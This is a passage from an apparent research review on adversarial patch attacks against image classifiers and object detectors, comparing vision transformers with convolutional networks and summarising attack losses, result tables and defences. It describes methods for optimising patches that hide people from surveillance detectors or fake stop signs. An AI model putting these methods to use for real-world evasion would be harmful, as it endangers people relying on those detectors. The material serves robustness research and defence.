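| + all queries, with momentum | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 39.8 |
| + class token, with momentum | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 40.6 |

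With momentum, the class-token loss lowered robust accuracy from 3.1% to 0.1% for ViT-B, from 13.2% to 1.9% for ViT-B-384 and from 16.8% to 13.1% for DeiT-B. In ViT-B-384 the patch covers only 0.17% of the image. If the other keys all have equal logits, the larger number of tiles raises the logit lead that the patch's key needs by only about 1.1.

The gain for DeiT-B-384, from 41.7% to 40.6%, is 11 images out of 1,000. Each search starts from random pixels, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

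Momentum accounts for much of the attack's success. On ViT-B and ViT-B-384, adding it to plain cross-entropy helped about as much as adding the class-token loss, and using both worked better than either alone. On DeiT-B, momentum lowered robust accuracy from 36.0% to 16.8%, while the class-token loss without momentum lowered it only to 33.7%. That a better optimiser closed so much of the gap suggests that neglected attention weights were probably not the main reason ordinary attacks fell short. The results support the gradient argument for the ViT models, but only weakly for DeiT-B.

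When combined with momentum, the version that targets all queries slightly weakened the attack on DeiT-B, raising robust accuracy from 16.8% to 19.3%. Pixel changes that mainly attract queries other than the class token's may be partly wasted. The class-token version performed as well or better in most tests.

Lovisotto and colleagues also tried Patch-RS, a black-box attack that makes random changes to the patch and uses no gradients. Under this attack, ViT-B kept 49.8% accuracy and DeiT-B kept 57.3%, well above their accuracy under the attack that used plain cross-entropy loss.

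### What the attack depends on

Normalising the queries and keys is essential. Without it, ViT-B kept 81.6% accuracy under the all-query loss with momentum, close to its 85.0% with no attack, and DeiT-B kept 78.3%. Cross-entropy alone cut ViT-B's accuracy to 3.1%. Lovisotto and colleagues think the losses of different heads were not comparable without normalisation. A few heads with large logits could then dominate the smooth maximum, and the attention loss could outweigh the cross-entropy, as it may have done when Fu and colleagues simply added their two losses.

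How the heads are combined matters less, as long as many of them take part. A plain average over all heads and layers did as well as the smooth maximum on ViT-B (0.1% for both) and slightly better on DeiT-B (17.5% against 19.3%), which fits the calculation that the two are nearly the same after normalisation. A hard maximum, which targets only the single best head at each step, left ViT-B at 45.5% and DeiT-B at 58.5%.

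Attacks on a single layer gave inconsistent results. For ViT-B, attacking only the first layer reduced robust accuracy to 0.0%, but attacking only the second left it at 39.1%. For DeiT-B, every single-layer attack was weaker than an attack using cross-entropy alone. Attacking the first layer left robust accuracy at 36.3%, even though that layer had the largest singular value of any that Lovisotto and colleagues measured. An attacker would have to try every layer, which is a practical reason for attacking them all together.

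A poorly designed attention loss is often much worse than none, because it competes with the cross-entropy loss for the same 768 pixel values. A failed attention attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is robust.

### Patch size

Lovisotto and colleagues shrank the patch while keeping it in the corner of its tile, using the class-token loss. Robust accuracy rose quickly:

| Patch size | Share of the tile | ViT-T | ViT-B | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
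|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| 14×14 | 77% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 24.2% |
| 12×12 | 56% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 17.6% | 39.2% |
| 10×10 | 39% | 5.9% | 22.3% | 38.0% | 52.8% |
| 8×8 | 25% | 34.7% | 50.1% | 51.2% | 65.3% |

An 8×8 patch controls 192 of the 768 numbers that make up its tile, and the original image fixes the rest. The model turns these numbers into a token with a linear map, so the patch can change the token much less than one that fills the whole tile. Even so, a patch covering 0.13% of the image lowered ViT-B's accuracy by about 35 points.

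All these patches lined up with the tile grid. A 16×16 patch placed half a tile off in both directions would cover a quarter of each of four tiles, without fully controlling any of them. The main results therefore apply to an attacker who can place the patch to the exact pixel, which is hard to do with a physical patch filmed by a camera, though easy when editing an image file.

### Targeted attacks

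Attention losses help little when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Lovisotto and colleagues targeted ImageNet's class 0 and counted how often the patch changed a correct prediction to that class. With momentum, the class-token loss raised the success rate from 42.7% to 43.6% for ViT-B and from 75.2% to 77.1% for DeiT-B, but lowered it from 23.8% to 22.4% for ViT-B-384. Without momentum, the same loss lowered the rate for ViT-B from 30.0% to 19.5%.

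They suggest that targeted attacks need a different balance between the cross-entropy and attention losses. An untargeted attack maximises the cross-entropy of the correct class, which has no upper limit. A targeted attack minimises the cross-entropy of the chosen class, which cannot fall below zero, so the attention loss may dominate once the attack is close to success. They tested only class 0 as a target, and it may not be typical of other classes.

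Another, simpler reason may be that a targeted attack needs a value vector that supports the chosen class, and an attention loss does nothing to create one.

### Are logits a better target than weights?

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested Patch-Fool's attention loss in their setting and found it far weaker than their own losses. It left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy, ViT-B-384 with 47.8% and DeiT-B with 52.9%. They took this to confirm that a loss on the attention weights suffers from the softmax's small gradients.

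But this test used a modified version of Patch-Fool. To compare the losses alone, they fixed the patch in the corner instead of placing it on the tile with the most attention, and replaced the Adam optimiser with projected gradient descent with momentum. They don't say whether they kept Patch-Fool's conflict handling.

That omission matters because Patch-Fool's loss did worse in this test than cross-entropy alone with momentum, which left DeiT-B with 16.8% robust accuracy. Fu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added their losses without conflict handling: DeiT-B's robust accuracy rose to 63.46%, compared with 18.95% when conflicts were handled. A missing or ineffective correction could therefore explain much of the difference that Lovisotto and colleagues attribute to the softmax. Their result shows that the logit loss is easier to use with a standard optimiser, but it doesn't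 isolate the effect of measuring attention before the softmax.

### Newer image encoders

The classifiers in these tests date from 2020 and 2021. Many later systems use encoders such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, or CLIP and SigLIP, both trained to match images with text. No published study seems to have repeated the 2022 comparison on any of these four encoders, optimising a single tile-sized patch once with an attention loss and once without.

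Patches trained without an attention loss can fool at least DINOv2. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 40×40 patch made with Brown and colleagues' original method cut the model's ImageNet accuracy from 83.8% to 7.2%. That patch has more than six times the area of those in the 2022 tests, and the paper doesn't measure how much attention it drew. The figures also need caution because the tables include an accuracy of 100.3% and several rows that are identical for two different attacks.

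*Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping* (2026) reports that DINOv2 mostly gave little attention to squares of unoptimised noise pasted into images. If a patch does capture this model's attention, it is probably because the patch was optimised, not just because it is conspicuous.

The recent attacks most similar to Attention-Fool target robots. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attacks vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models it attacks are built on OpenVLA, which combines features from DINOv2 and SigLIP. Part of the loss compares each image with and without the patch, and rewards any increase in the share of attention from important instruction words that goes to the patch. The loss measures this attention in the language model that processes the encoder's output, so it doesn't test whether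 a patch can capture attention inside DINOv2 or SigLIP.

This attention loss also contributed little. In one set of tests, the robot completed 97% of its tasks without a patch and 61.5% with the full attack. When Lu and colleagues dropped the attention loss, the robot completed 62.5%, a difference of four trials in 400. Dropping the part that pushes the encoder's features away from their normal values raised the completion rate to 85.75%.

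*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a printable patch optimised with a similar loss, which raises the attention weights from the queries that determine the robot's actions. *DRIFT* (2026) reports the attention a patch received in π0, another robot model. The patch covered 3.5% of one camera's image tokens. In the first three steps of a failed attempt to pick up a bowl, it took 28% to 33% of the attention that the word "bowl" gave to that image, compared with 1.7% for the same region without the patch. These figures cover only one word in one failed attempt, and were again measured in the layers that combine image and text.

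Other recent work has disturbed attention in the newer encoders without testing a tile-sized patch. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) shows that slight changes to an image can alter the class token's attention maps in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. *VIP* (2025) defines an attack directly on the attention weights of vision-language models, whose encoders include CLIP and EVA-CLIP.

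The design of DINOv3 would not prevent a repeat of the 2022 test. According to *REDI* (2026), a paper on reducing the number of tokens, the version it studied processes an image as 201 tokens: a class token, four registers and 196 tiles. The class-token loss requires only a query for the class token and a key for the tile covered by the patch, and DINOv3 would have both. The registers could make the attack harder if their keys already have high logits.

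## Are vision transformers easier to fool with a patch than convolutional networks?

Vision transformers have mostly been easier to fool than convolutional networks of similar size when an attacker has full access to the model and can fill one tile exactly with a patch. Earlier studies suggested the opposite, but they mostly tested faint changes spread over the whole image.

### Why transformers seemed more robust

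Fu and colleagues repeated this kind of test on publicly released models, including ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. When each pixel could change by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image, DeiT-S had 53.7% accuracy and ResNet50 had 35.0%. At a limit of 0.005, their accuracy fell to 2.9% and 0.2%, so neither model was robust in practice. A common explanation for the transformers' lead was that attention draws on the whole image, so a local disturbance should matter less.

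An early comparison, *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021), tested a patch attack that pastes pieces of texture onto the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy, against 19.7% for ResNet50. But the DeiT training recipe includes strong data augmentation, such as CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and the ResNet50 had been trained without any. A ResNet50 trained with CutMix and random image distortions kept 52.4%, more than DeiT-S. The transformer's apparent advantage could therefore come entirely from its training.

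### A comparison with matched training

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2022) removed the difference in training by using exactly the DeiT recipe for ResNets. They paired DeiT-S (22 million parameters, 79.9% accuracy) with ResNet50 (25 million, 78.8%), and DeiT-T (5 million, 72.2%) with ResNet18 (12 million, 69.4%).

Their attack optimises one tile for 10,000 steps using only cross-entropy and doesn't limit how much the tile can change, so both kinds of network face the same attack. For comparison, they also damaged randomly chosen tiles with 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at the highest severity. They computed fooling rates only on images that both models in a pair classified correctly.

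| Fooling rate (%) | ResNet50 | DeiT-S | ResNet18 | DeiT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 optimised tile | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 2 optimised tiles | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
| 4 optimised tiles | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |
| 32 corrupted tiles | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96 corrupted tiles | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| All 196 tiles corrupted | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |

One optimised tile fooled DeiT-S twice as often as it fooled ResNet50, and more often than natural corruption of the entire image fooled DeiT-S. Natural corruption reversed the order, with the ResNets making more errors. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) similarly reports that DeiT-S remained much more robust than ResNet50 on images unlike the training data, even when ResNet50 was also trained with the DeiT recipe.

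The gap in patch attacks probably doesn't come from stopping the search too early on the ResNets. Successful attacks needed an average of 455 steps on ResNet50 and 294 on DeiT-S, far fewer than the 10,000 allowed. DeiT-S was also easier to fool than ResNet50 when the attacker aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, with fooling rates of 24.9% and 7.4%.

### Gu and colleagues' explanation

Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. In their attention maps, DeiT gave less weight to a corrupted tile on the main object and still classified the image correctly. When they optimised the tile instead, attention moved towards it. This fits how queries and keys work, because random damage is unlikely to produce a key that matches most queries, whereas an optimiser can search for one. A ResNet has no attention weights to help it ignore a damaged region, and its feature maps looked almost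 the same with and without the corruption.

They also attacked other architectures. MLP-Mixer cuts images into tiles as a vision transformer does, but mixes them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. One optimised tile fooled it 31.4% of the time, about the same rate as for ResNet50. Swin, a transformer that limits attention in each layer to small windows of the image, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. LeViT, which combines convolution and attention, fell between the convolutional networks and the transformers in robustness.

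These results suggest that the weakness comes from attention across the whole image, not from cutting the image into tiles. They are weaker evidence than the matched pairs because the architectures differ in several ways. Limiting attention to windows may also make a model more vulnerable to faint changes. In Fu and colleagues' tests with changes of 0.001, the released Swin-T model kept 38.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for DeiT-S.

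### How much of the tile changes

Fu and colleagues' patch tests on released models agree with the matched comparison when the attacker replaces a whole tile. When the attack used only cross-entropy loss, accuracy fell to 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet50. The largest models had nearly the same accuracy, at 22.12% for DeiT-B and 22.64% for ResNet152.

They then limited either the number of pixels that could change or the size of each change. A tile has 256 pixels.

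| Permitted change within one tile | DeiT-S robust accuracy | ResNet50 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels, by any amount | 68.99% | 57.01% |
| About 50 pixels, by any amount | 59.74% | 48.96% |
| About 150 pixels, by any amount | 26.84% | 30.69% |
| About 250 pixels, by any amount | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| All pixels, by up to 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| All pixels, by up to 32/255 | 45.83% | 35.18% |
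| All pixels, by up to 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| All pixels, by any amount | 6.25% | 24.00% |

DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet50 when the attacker changed only a few pixels or changed all of them slightly, but less robust when the attacker could rewrite most of the tile. When the same 250 pixels were spread over the whole image, DeiT-S was again more robust, with 3.57% accuracy compared with 0.16% for ResNet50.

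Gu and colleagues' matched models did not show this reversal for weak changes. With a limit of 8/255 on one tile, the fooling rate was 4.1% for DeiT-S and 2.9% for ResNet50. With the same limit on a 32×32 patch, it was 38.7% for DeiT-S and 20.9% for ResNet50. By contrast, Fu and colleagues' ResNet50 lost about a third of its correct answers to an 8/255 change in one tile. The sizes of these effects aren't comparable because the attacks differ, partly in that Fu and colleagues chose the location for each image. But the models rank differently in the two studies, which suggests that the reversal partly reflects how the released ResNets were trained.

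### Where the patch sits

In their main tests, Lovisotto and colleagues put the patch in the top-left corner, which made ResNet50 look more robust than it is. When they moved the patch to the centre, ResNet50's robust accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%. ViT-B's was 0.1% in the corner and 0.2% in the centre under their class-token loss. DeiT-B's fell from 13.1% to 11.7%.

The attack on ResNet50 used cross-entropy alone, because ResNet50 has no attention to target, but the extra attention loss doesn't explain why the transformers ranked lower. With cross-entropy and momentum, a patch in the centre left ViT-B at 2.4% and DeiT-B at 20.9%, both still below ResNet50. The strength of the search matters more. Without momentum, the same attack left DeiT-B at 44.2% and ResNet50 at 41.5%, which would have ranked DeiT-B as slightly more robust.

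One transformer, DeiT-B-384, was more robust than ResNet50 with the patch in the centre of the image. It kept 42.3% accuracy under the strongest attack there, but its input is larger, so the patch covered only a third as large a share of the image.

Gu and colleagues measured the fooling rate at all 196 tile positions, using about 100 images for each. For ResNet50, the rate averaged 15% over the four corner tiles and 42% over the four central ones. For DeiT-S, the averages were 66% and 72.5%. DeiT-S had the higher rate at every position, but the gap was larger at the corners than in the center.

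The researchers suggest that a patch works better in the centre of the image against a ResNet because central pixels can influence more of the network's units than corner pixels can. In a vision transformer, every tile can interact directly with every other. ImageNet photographs also tend to have the main object in the middle, which could explain the pattern instead, so the researchers repeated the test on ResNet18 using images with objects in the corners. The fooling rate was still higher in the centre (56%) than in the corners (40%), and they concluded that the pattern comes from the architecture rather than the data.

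The maps suggest that both factors contribute. On ordinary images, ResNet18's fooling rate was 56% with the patch in the centre and 19% with it in the corners. This 37-point difference shrank to 16 points when the objects were in the corners, although the two sets of images may differ in other ways.

### When the patch straddles tiles

All the results so far use patches aligned with the tile grid, but a randomly placed 16×16 patch overlaps four tiles nearly nine times out of ten. When Gu and colleagues placed patches at random positions and optimised them there, the fooling rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%.

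They report that the transformer was still easier to fool than the ResNet, but give no new figure for ResNet50. If ResNet50's fooling rate stayed near 30.6%, as we might expect for a network without a tile grid, the gap narrowed from about 31 points to 17. Precise alignment of the patch with the grid would then account for nearly half of the transformer's disadvantage.

Moving a finished patch weakens the attack much more. Patches made for DeiT-S fooled it only about 0.3% of the time after a one-pixel shift and about 8% of the time after a 16-pixel shift, which lines the patch up with the next tile. The 8% rate is a small fraction of the original 61.5%, although Gu and colleagues call such patches "highly effective". The rate for DeiT-T was higher, at 28% to 29%, while patches made for either ResNet worked less than 1% of the time after any shift.

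*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes the need for alignment as a major obstacle to using these patches in the real world, and aims to make patches that tolerate misalignment. The 47.9% result shows that an attacker who knows the patch's final position doesn't need alignment. The difficulty is making one patch that works at positions the attacker can't predict.

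### Training and normalisation

Training can change a transformer's robustness as much as many architectural differences do. ViT-B and DeiT-B share an architecture, but ViT-B was pretrained on a larger dataset, while DeiT-B relied on strong data augmentation. Under Lovisotto and colleagues' corner attack with cross-entropy and momentum, DeiT-B kept about 14 points more accuracy than ViT-B. Comparing a released ViT-B with a released ResNet50 therefore can't show how much of the difference in robustness comes from attention.

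Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, can also narrow the gap. Fu and colleagues trained DeiT-T and ResNet18 on faint attacks that covered the whole image. Under a one-tile patch attack, DeiT-T's robust accuracy rose from 4.01% to 22.48%, and ResNet18's rose from 12.66% to 23.48%. With two tiles, however, the trained DeiT-T's robust accuracy was 6.25% and the trained ResNet18's was 11.58%.

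The effect of normalisation is harder to separate from that of architecture. Gu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, with and without two techniques found in some large convolutional networks. Weight standardisation rescales the weights of each filter, and group normalisation rescales groups of features using statistics from one image rather than a whole batch. The fooling rate rose from 35.9% with neither technique to 51.3% with weight standardisation, 52.6% with group normalisation and 71.1% with both. Accuracy on unattacked images stayed between 92.0% and 93.8%.

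That increase of 35 points is larger than the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet50 on ImageNet. The matched pairs control for the training recipe and pretraining, but standard ResNets use batch normalisation, while DeiT normalises each token separately. Some of the gap could therefore come from normalisation instead of attention. A ResNet50 with group normalisation, trained with the DeiT recipe, would help test this, but Gu and colleagues don't report one.

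### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the matched white-box comparison on newer models. Most recent results come from testing patches made for one model on another, which can reverse the ranking.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested ten existing patches that had been optimised on three convolutional networks. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9% for ResNet50, but only from 85.1% to 82.7% for ViT-B and from 85.7% to 83.7% for Swin-T. They read this as evidence that models with global attention are more robust. But patches optimised on convolutional networks may transfer better to other convolutional networks, and global attention may not explain Swin-T's small drop, since its attention is mostly local. The test also doesn't cover patches optimised directly on ViT-B, which an attacker with access to the model could make.

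*Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches designed for convolutional object detectors on transformer classifiers and found that they transferred. It leaves a comparison with random noise and ordinary patches to future work, so some of the errors may come from covering part of the image rather than from the optimised pattern.

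## How do patches make convolutional detectors miss objects or report false ones?

Although a purely convolutional detector has no attention weights to capture, a patch can still make it miss objects or report false ones by changing the scores of candidate boxes, including boxes the patch doesn't touch.

### How a box disappears

Several early attacks targeted YOLOv2, which divides the image into a grid. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) attacks a version with a 19×19 grid, in which each cell predicts five boxes, or 1,805 in total. For each box, the network predicts an objectness score, a position and size, and a probability for each of 80 classes. It discards the box if the objectness score times the highest class probability is below a threshold.

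Suppose a box on a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.95. Its score is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, above a threshold of 0.5. If a patch lowers the objectness to 0.4, the score falls to 0.38 and the detector drops the box, even though the "person" probability is still 0.95. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector would keep the box, and the attacker would have to push the objectness below about 0.26 to remove it.

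If a patch suppresses only the highest-scoring box on an object, non-maximum suppression keeps the next highest, so the attacker has to lower the scores of all the boxes on that object.

This made some researchers doubt that patches would work on detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that stop signs designed to fool a stand-in model did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. It argues that detectors are probably harder to attack because they have to find bounding boxes themselves. In *DPatch*, Faster R-CNN likewise still recognised the objects in a scene containing Brown and colleagues' toaster patch. But neither attack optimised its pattern against a detector's own outputs, and later attacks that did were much more successful.

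### Hiding the object that carries the patch

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, optimised a universal patch that hides the person holding it from YOLOv2. They pasted the patch onto each person the detector found in the Inria dataset of pedestrian photographs, varying the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast. They then minimised the highest objectness score in the image, plus two smaller terms that penalise colours a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. When the highest-scoring box falls below another, the optimisation starts lowering the other box's score.

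They also tried lowering the probability of the class "person", and lowering the product of this probability and the objectness. They measured recall at a score threshold of 0.4:

| Patch on the person | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Optimised to lower the class probability | 77.58% |
| Optimised to lower the product | 39.31% |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.46% |

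Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own output on the unpatched images as the correct answers, so the table measures the share of those detections that survive. The first row is therefore 100% even if YOLOv2 missed some people. Covering part of the body with a random patch lowers the share by about 13 points, and optimising the patch for low objectness lowers it by another 61.

Lowering the class probability tends to make the detector label the person as something else instead of removing the box. One patch, optimised to lower the product of the class probability and the objectness score, ended up looking like a teddy bear, a class in the detector's training data. Thys and colleagues note that such a patch is less likely to work on a detector trained without that class.

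Eykholt and colleagues used a similar loss to hide stop signs, the highest "stop sign" probability in any box. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, added a term that rewards changes to the object's features in the detector's hidden layers. They credit this term with a 7% increase in the distance and angle at which their patches work.

### Making the patch the only object

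DPatch is a remote patch: it doesn't touch the objects it hides. The attacker places it in a corner of the image and sets a false ground truth in which the patch is the only object. The attacker then adjusts the patch's pixels to minimise the detector's ordinary training loss against this ground truth. That loss covers both the class and the position of the bounding box. In the targeted version, the attacker also chooses the class, such as "tv". For the untargeted version, the paper's formula instead maximises the loss on the real objects, but its description of the training procedure again uses the patch's box, with the class label set to 0.

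The tests used Pascal VOC 2007, which has 20 object classes. A 40×40 untargeted patch lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 2.90%. For YOLO, the paper reports a drop from 65.70% to 0, but its listed per-class scores average 3.4%. A 20×20 patch with the target class "tv" lowered Faster R-CNN's reported mAP to 0.98%. In four example images, the only object the detector reported was a television at the patch, with a probability of at least 0.997.

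The target class mattered more than the size or position of the patch. With "cow" as the target, Faster R-CNN scored 0.38% with a 20×20 patch and 0.29% with an 80×80 patch. With "boat" as the target, it scored 33.50%. With "bike", it scored about 25% whether the patch stayed in the corner or moved around the image.

To see how the patch worked, the researchers examined where the detectors placed their candidate regions. YOLO's regions were spread over the whole grid without a patch, but a patch in the top-left corner concentrated them in the two cells where it lay. Faster R-CNN's regions also became concentrated around the patch. The detectors produce this effect through objectness scores and region proposals, though it resembles captured attention.

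### Suppressing the whole scene

In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) found that DPatch never restricts the patch's pixels to the range of values an image can contain, so the patch may be impossible to print or even to save as an ordinary image file.

Their own attack uses no false answer key. It uses projected gradient descent, which keeps every pixel valid, to maximise the detector's training loss on the real boxes and classes, averaged over many images and over random positions, sizes, angles and brightness levels. They tested both methods on YOLOv3 with the COCO dataset, using an overlap threshold of 0.5 to decide which boxes were correct. The table shows mAP at two score thresholds:

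| Patch | Score threshold 0.001 | Score threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 40.9% |
| DPatch, any pixel values | 9.21% | 4.88% |
| Lee and Kolter, any pixel values | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| DPatch, valid pixel values | 39.6% | 26.8% |
| Lee and Kolter, valid pixel values | 13.8% | 7.2% |

Lee and Kolter's valid patch lowered mAP from 55.4% to 13.8% at one threshold and from 40.9% to 7.2% at another. They summarise the result as a fall from 55.4 to single digits, which compares scores at different thresholds.

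DPatch did worse in the lower half of the table partly because its patches were limited to valid pixel values, and partly because they moved, rotated and shrank to as little as 80×80 pixels. The unrestricted patches stayed in the top-left corner at 120×120 pixels. Randomly placed patches also sometimes covered an object, so some of the damage came from blocking objects rather than from a distance.

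Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch struggles because its false target contains only one object, the patch. That object lies in a single grid cell, which dominates the loss, so once the detector recognises the patch, reporting other objects adds little loss. They observed that the detector often found the patch with high confidence and still detected the other objects. In their own attack, every cell containing a real object contributes to the loss, so the search favours patches that suppress all the real objects.

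### Why mAP can overstate suppression

A patch can lower mAP without hiding any objects. Suppose a detector finds all five dogs in a test set of five images, one dog per image, with no false boxes. Its average precision is 100%. A patch then adds one false "dog" box to each image, and all the false boxes score higher than the real dogs. The detector still finds every dog, but precision is at most 50% at any confidence threshold, so average precision falls to 50% or less.

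Scores for individual classes help separate missed objects from false boxes, because a false box lowers only the score of its own class. DPatch's "tv" patch reduced Faster R-CNN's average precision for buses from 81.10% to 0.53%. False televisions can't explain that drop, so the detector must have missed, misplaced or mislabelled the buses. The "bike" patch left an average precision of 0.03% for bikes and about 27% for the other classes, so the detector probably both missed real bikes and reported false ones.

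False boxes may also account for some of the damage in Lee and Kolter's test. Their valid patch developed zebra stripes, and zebras had the lowest average precision of any class, 1.27%, at the lowest score threshold. The detector reporting false zebras at the patch would explain this, but the published scores don't separate false boxes from missed objects.

### How a remote patch exploits context

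In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) attacked YOLOv2 with a 100×100-pixel patch near the top-left corner of a 416×416 image, covering about 6% of the image. For each class, they used only images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch, and they ignored any false boxes that overlapped it. Their loss lowers the probability of the chosen class wherever a real object of that class appears, and does not target objectness.

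With a separate patch for each image, mAP on Pascal VOC fell from 76.04% to 55.42%. A white square, random noise and a picture of an unrelated object each left mAP within 0.3 points of the original, so the optimised pattern caused the drop. A universal patch for each class, optimised on half the images and tested on the rest, lowered mAP from 76.85% to 56.24%. Attacking objectness instead of class probability lowered mAP from 76.04% to 58.49%.

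The effect varied by class. The universal patches reduced average precision from 79.25% to 29.66% for aeroplanes, but only from 77.39% to 77.12% for dining tables. Aeroplanes often appear against the sky, so the detector may rely more on their surroundings to detect them, but Saha and colleagues did not test this.

Their explanation is that a fast detector processes the whole image at once and learns to use the scene as evidence for each object. Each unit in YOLOv2's final layer has a receptive field that covers the whole image, so any part of the image can influence it. A patch in the corner can therefore supply false evidence about an object on the other side.

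To test this, they replaced the filters in YOLOv2's later layers with 1×1 filters, which read only one position on the feature map and so stop information from spreading further. The patch then had no effect, with mAP at 59.55% before the attack and 59.57% after it. This is strong evidence that the remote attack depends on wide receptive fields. But the restriction also lowered the detector's mAP on clean images by 17 points, because it could no longer use context or process large objects as a whole.

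Saha and colleagues therefore looked for a way to keep the wide receptive field but make the detector rely on it less. During training, they compute the gradient of each detection's class score with respect to the features at every position in an intermediate layer. If β is the total size of the gradient at one position, the share that falls inside the detected box is

share = (sum of β inside the box) / (sum of β over the whole feature map)

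They add a term to the training loss that rewards a larger share, so that each detection depends mainly on the features within its own box. The permitted area grows with the object, unlike the fixed limit imposed by 1×1 filters. They compared this with other training methods, making new universal patches for each model:

| YOLOv2 model | mAP without attack | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.85% | 56.24% |
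| 1×1 filters in later layers | 59.55% | 59.57% |
| Gradient term | 76.09% | 64.84% |
| Training with objects pasted out of context | 65.67% | 60.35% |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps per patch | 70.47% | 50.47% |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 steps per patch | 64.01% | 41.55% |

The gradient term recovered 8.6 of the roughly 20 points lost to the patch and lowered the score on clean images by only 0.76 points on average. Some classes lost more, including about five points for sheep and potted plants and three for bottles. Training also needs an extra gradient calculation. The protection was weaker against patches made for single images, which still lowered the model's mAP from 75.83% to 61.31%.

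The method reduces the average influence of the surroundings on the training images, but doesn't limit what an unusual patch can do. Only the 1×1 filters stopped the attack completely.

### Creating objects that are not there

Creating a false object is simpler than hiding one far from the patch, because the attacker needs to control only the boxes at the patch. Eykholt and colleagues optimised a sticker that made YOLOv2 report a stop sign. They first raised a box's objectness to 0.2, then focused on raising its probability of "stop sign". In this test, YOLOv2 kept any box whose objectness multiplied by its class probability was at least 0.1, so an objectness of 0.2 and a class probability of 0.5 were enough.

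The researchers put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers called these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack than on hiding real signs.

Zhao and colleagues made a more reliable version for YOLOv3. Their loss raises the objectness and the probability of the chosen class at the grid cell containing the centre of the patch. The patch fills more of the image as the camera approaches, and YOLOv3 handles different sizes with separate outputs for small, medium and large objects. Zhao and colleagues found the small-object output easiest to fool because it relies on fewer pixels.

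They therefore nested one pattern inside another. The search changes the whole patch when it looks small, and only the centre when it looks large. The small-object output can then respond to the whole patch from far away and to its centre from close up. On a cloudy day, a 60 cm poster made YOLOv3 report the false object in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, from every angle tested up to 60°. From straight ahead, the rate stayed above 80% out to 25 metres. In bright sun, it fell rapidly beyond 15 metres.

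### How false boxes delete or crowd out true ones

A false box can also remove a correct box through non-maximum suppression. For example, a correct "person" box might fit a pedestrian exactly and score 0.855, while a patch creates a second "person" box of the same size, 100 pixels wide, shifted 36 pixels to the side and scoring 0.95. The two boxes share 64 of the 136 pixels they span horizontally, so their overlap is 0.47. With a suppression threshold of 0.45, the algorithm keeps the false box and deletes the correct one. If a box needs an overlap of at least 0.5 with the pedestrian to count as correct, the detector now misses the pedestrian and reports a false object.

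Only shifts between about 33 and 38 pixels produce this double error. With a smaller shift, the remaining box would still count as correct, and with a larger one, the detector would keep both boxes. A stricter test, which requires an overlap of 0.75 for a correct box, widens the range to between about 15 and 37 pixels.

Most detectors apply non-maximum suppression to each class separately, so a false "sofa" box can't delete a "person" box. But Faster R-CNN's region proposals don't have classes yet, so a false proposal can delete an overlapping true one for any class of object. The detector then passes only a limited number of the highest-scoring proposals to its second stage, so false proposals can also crowd out true ones they don't overlap, which may be part of how DPatch works.

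An attacker can also make the detector report many false boxes. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) shrinks the predicted boxes so that they barely overlap and non-maximum suppression cannot remove them. In its strongest results, 99.9% of the detections were false and mAP fell to 0.

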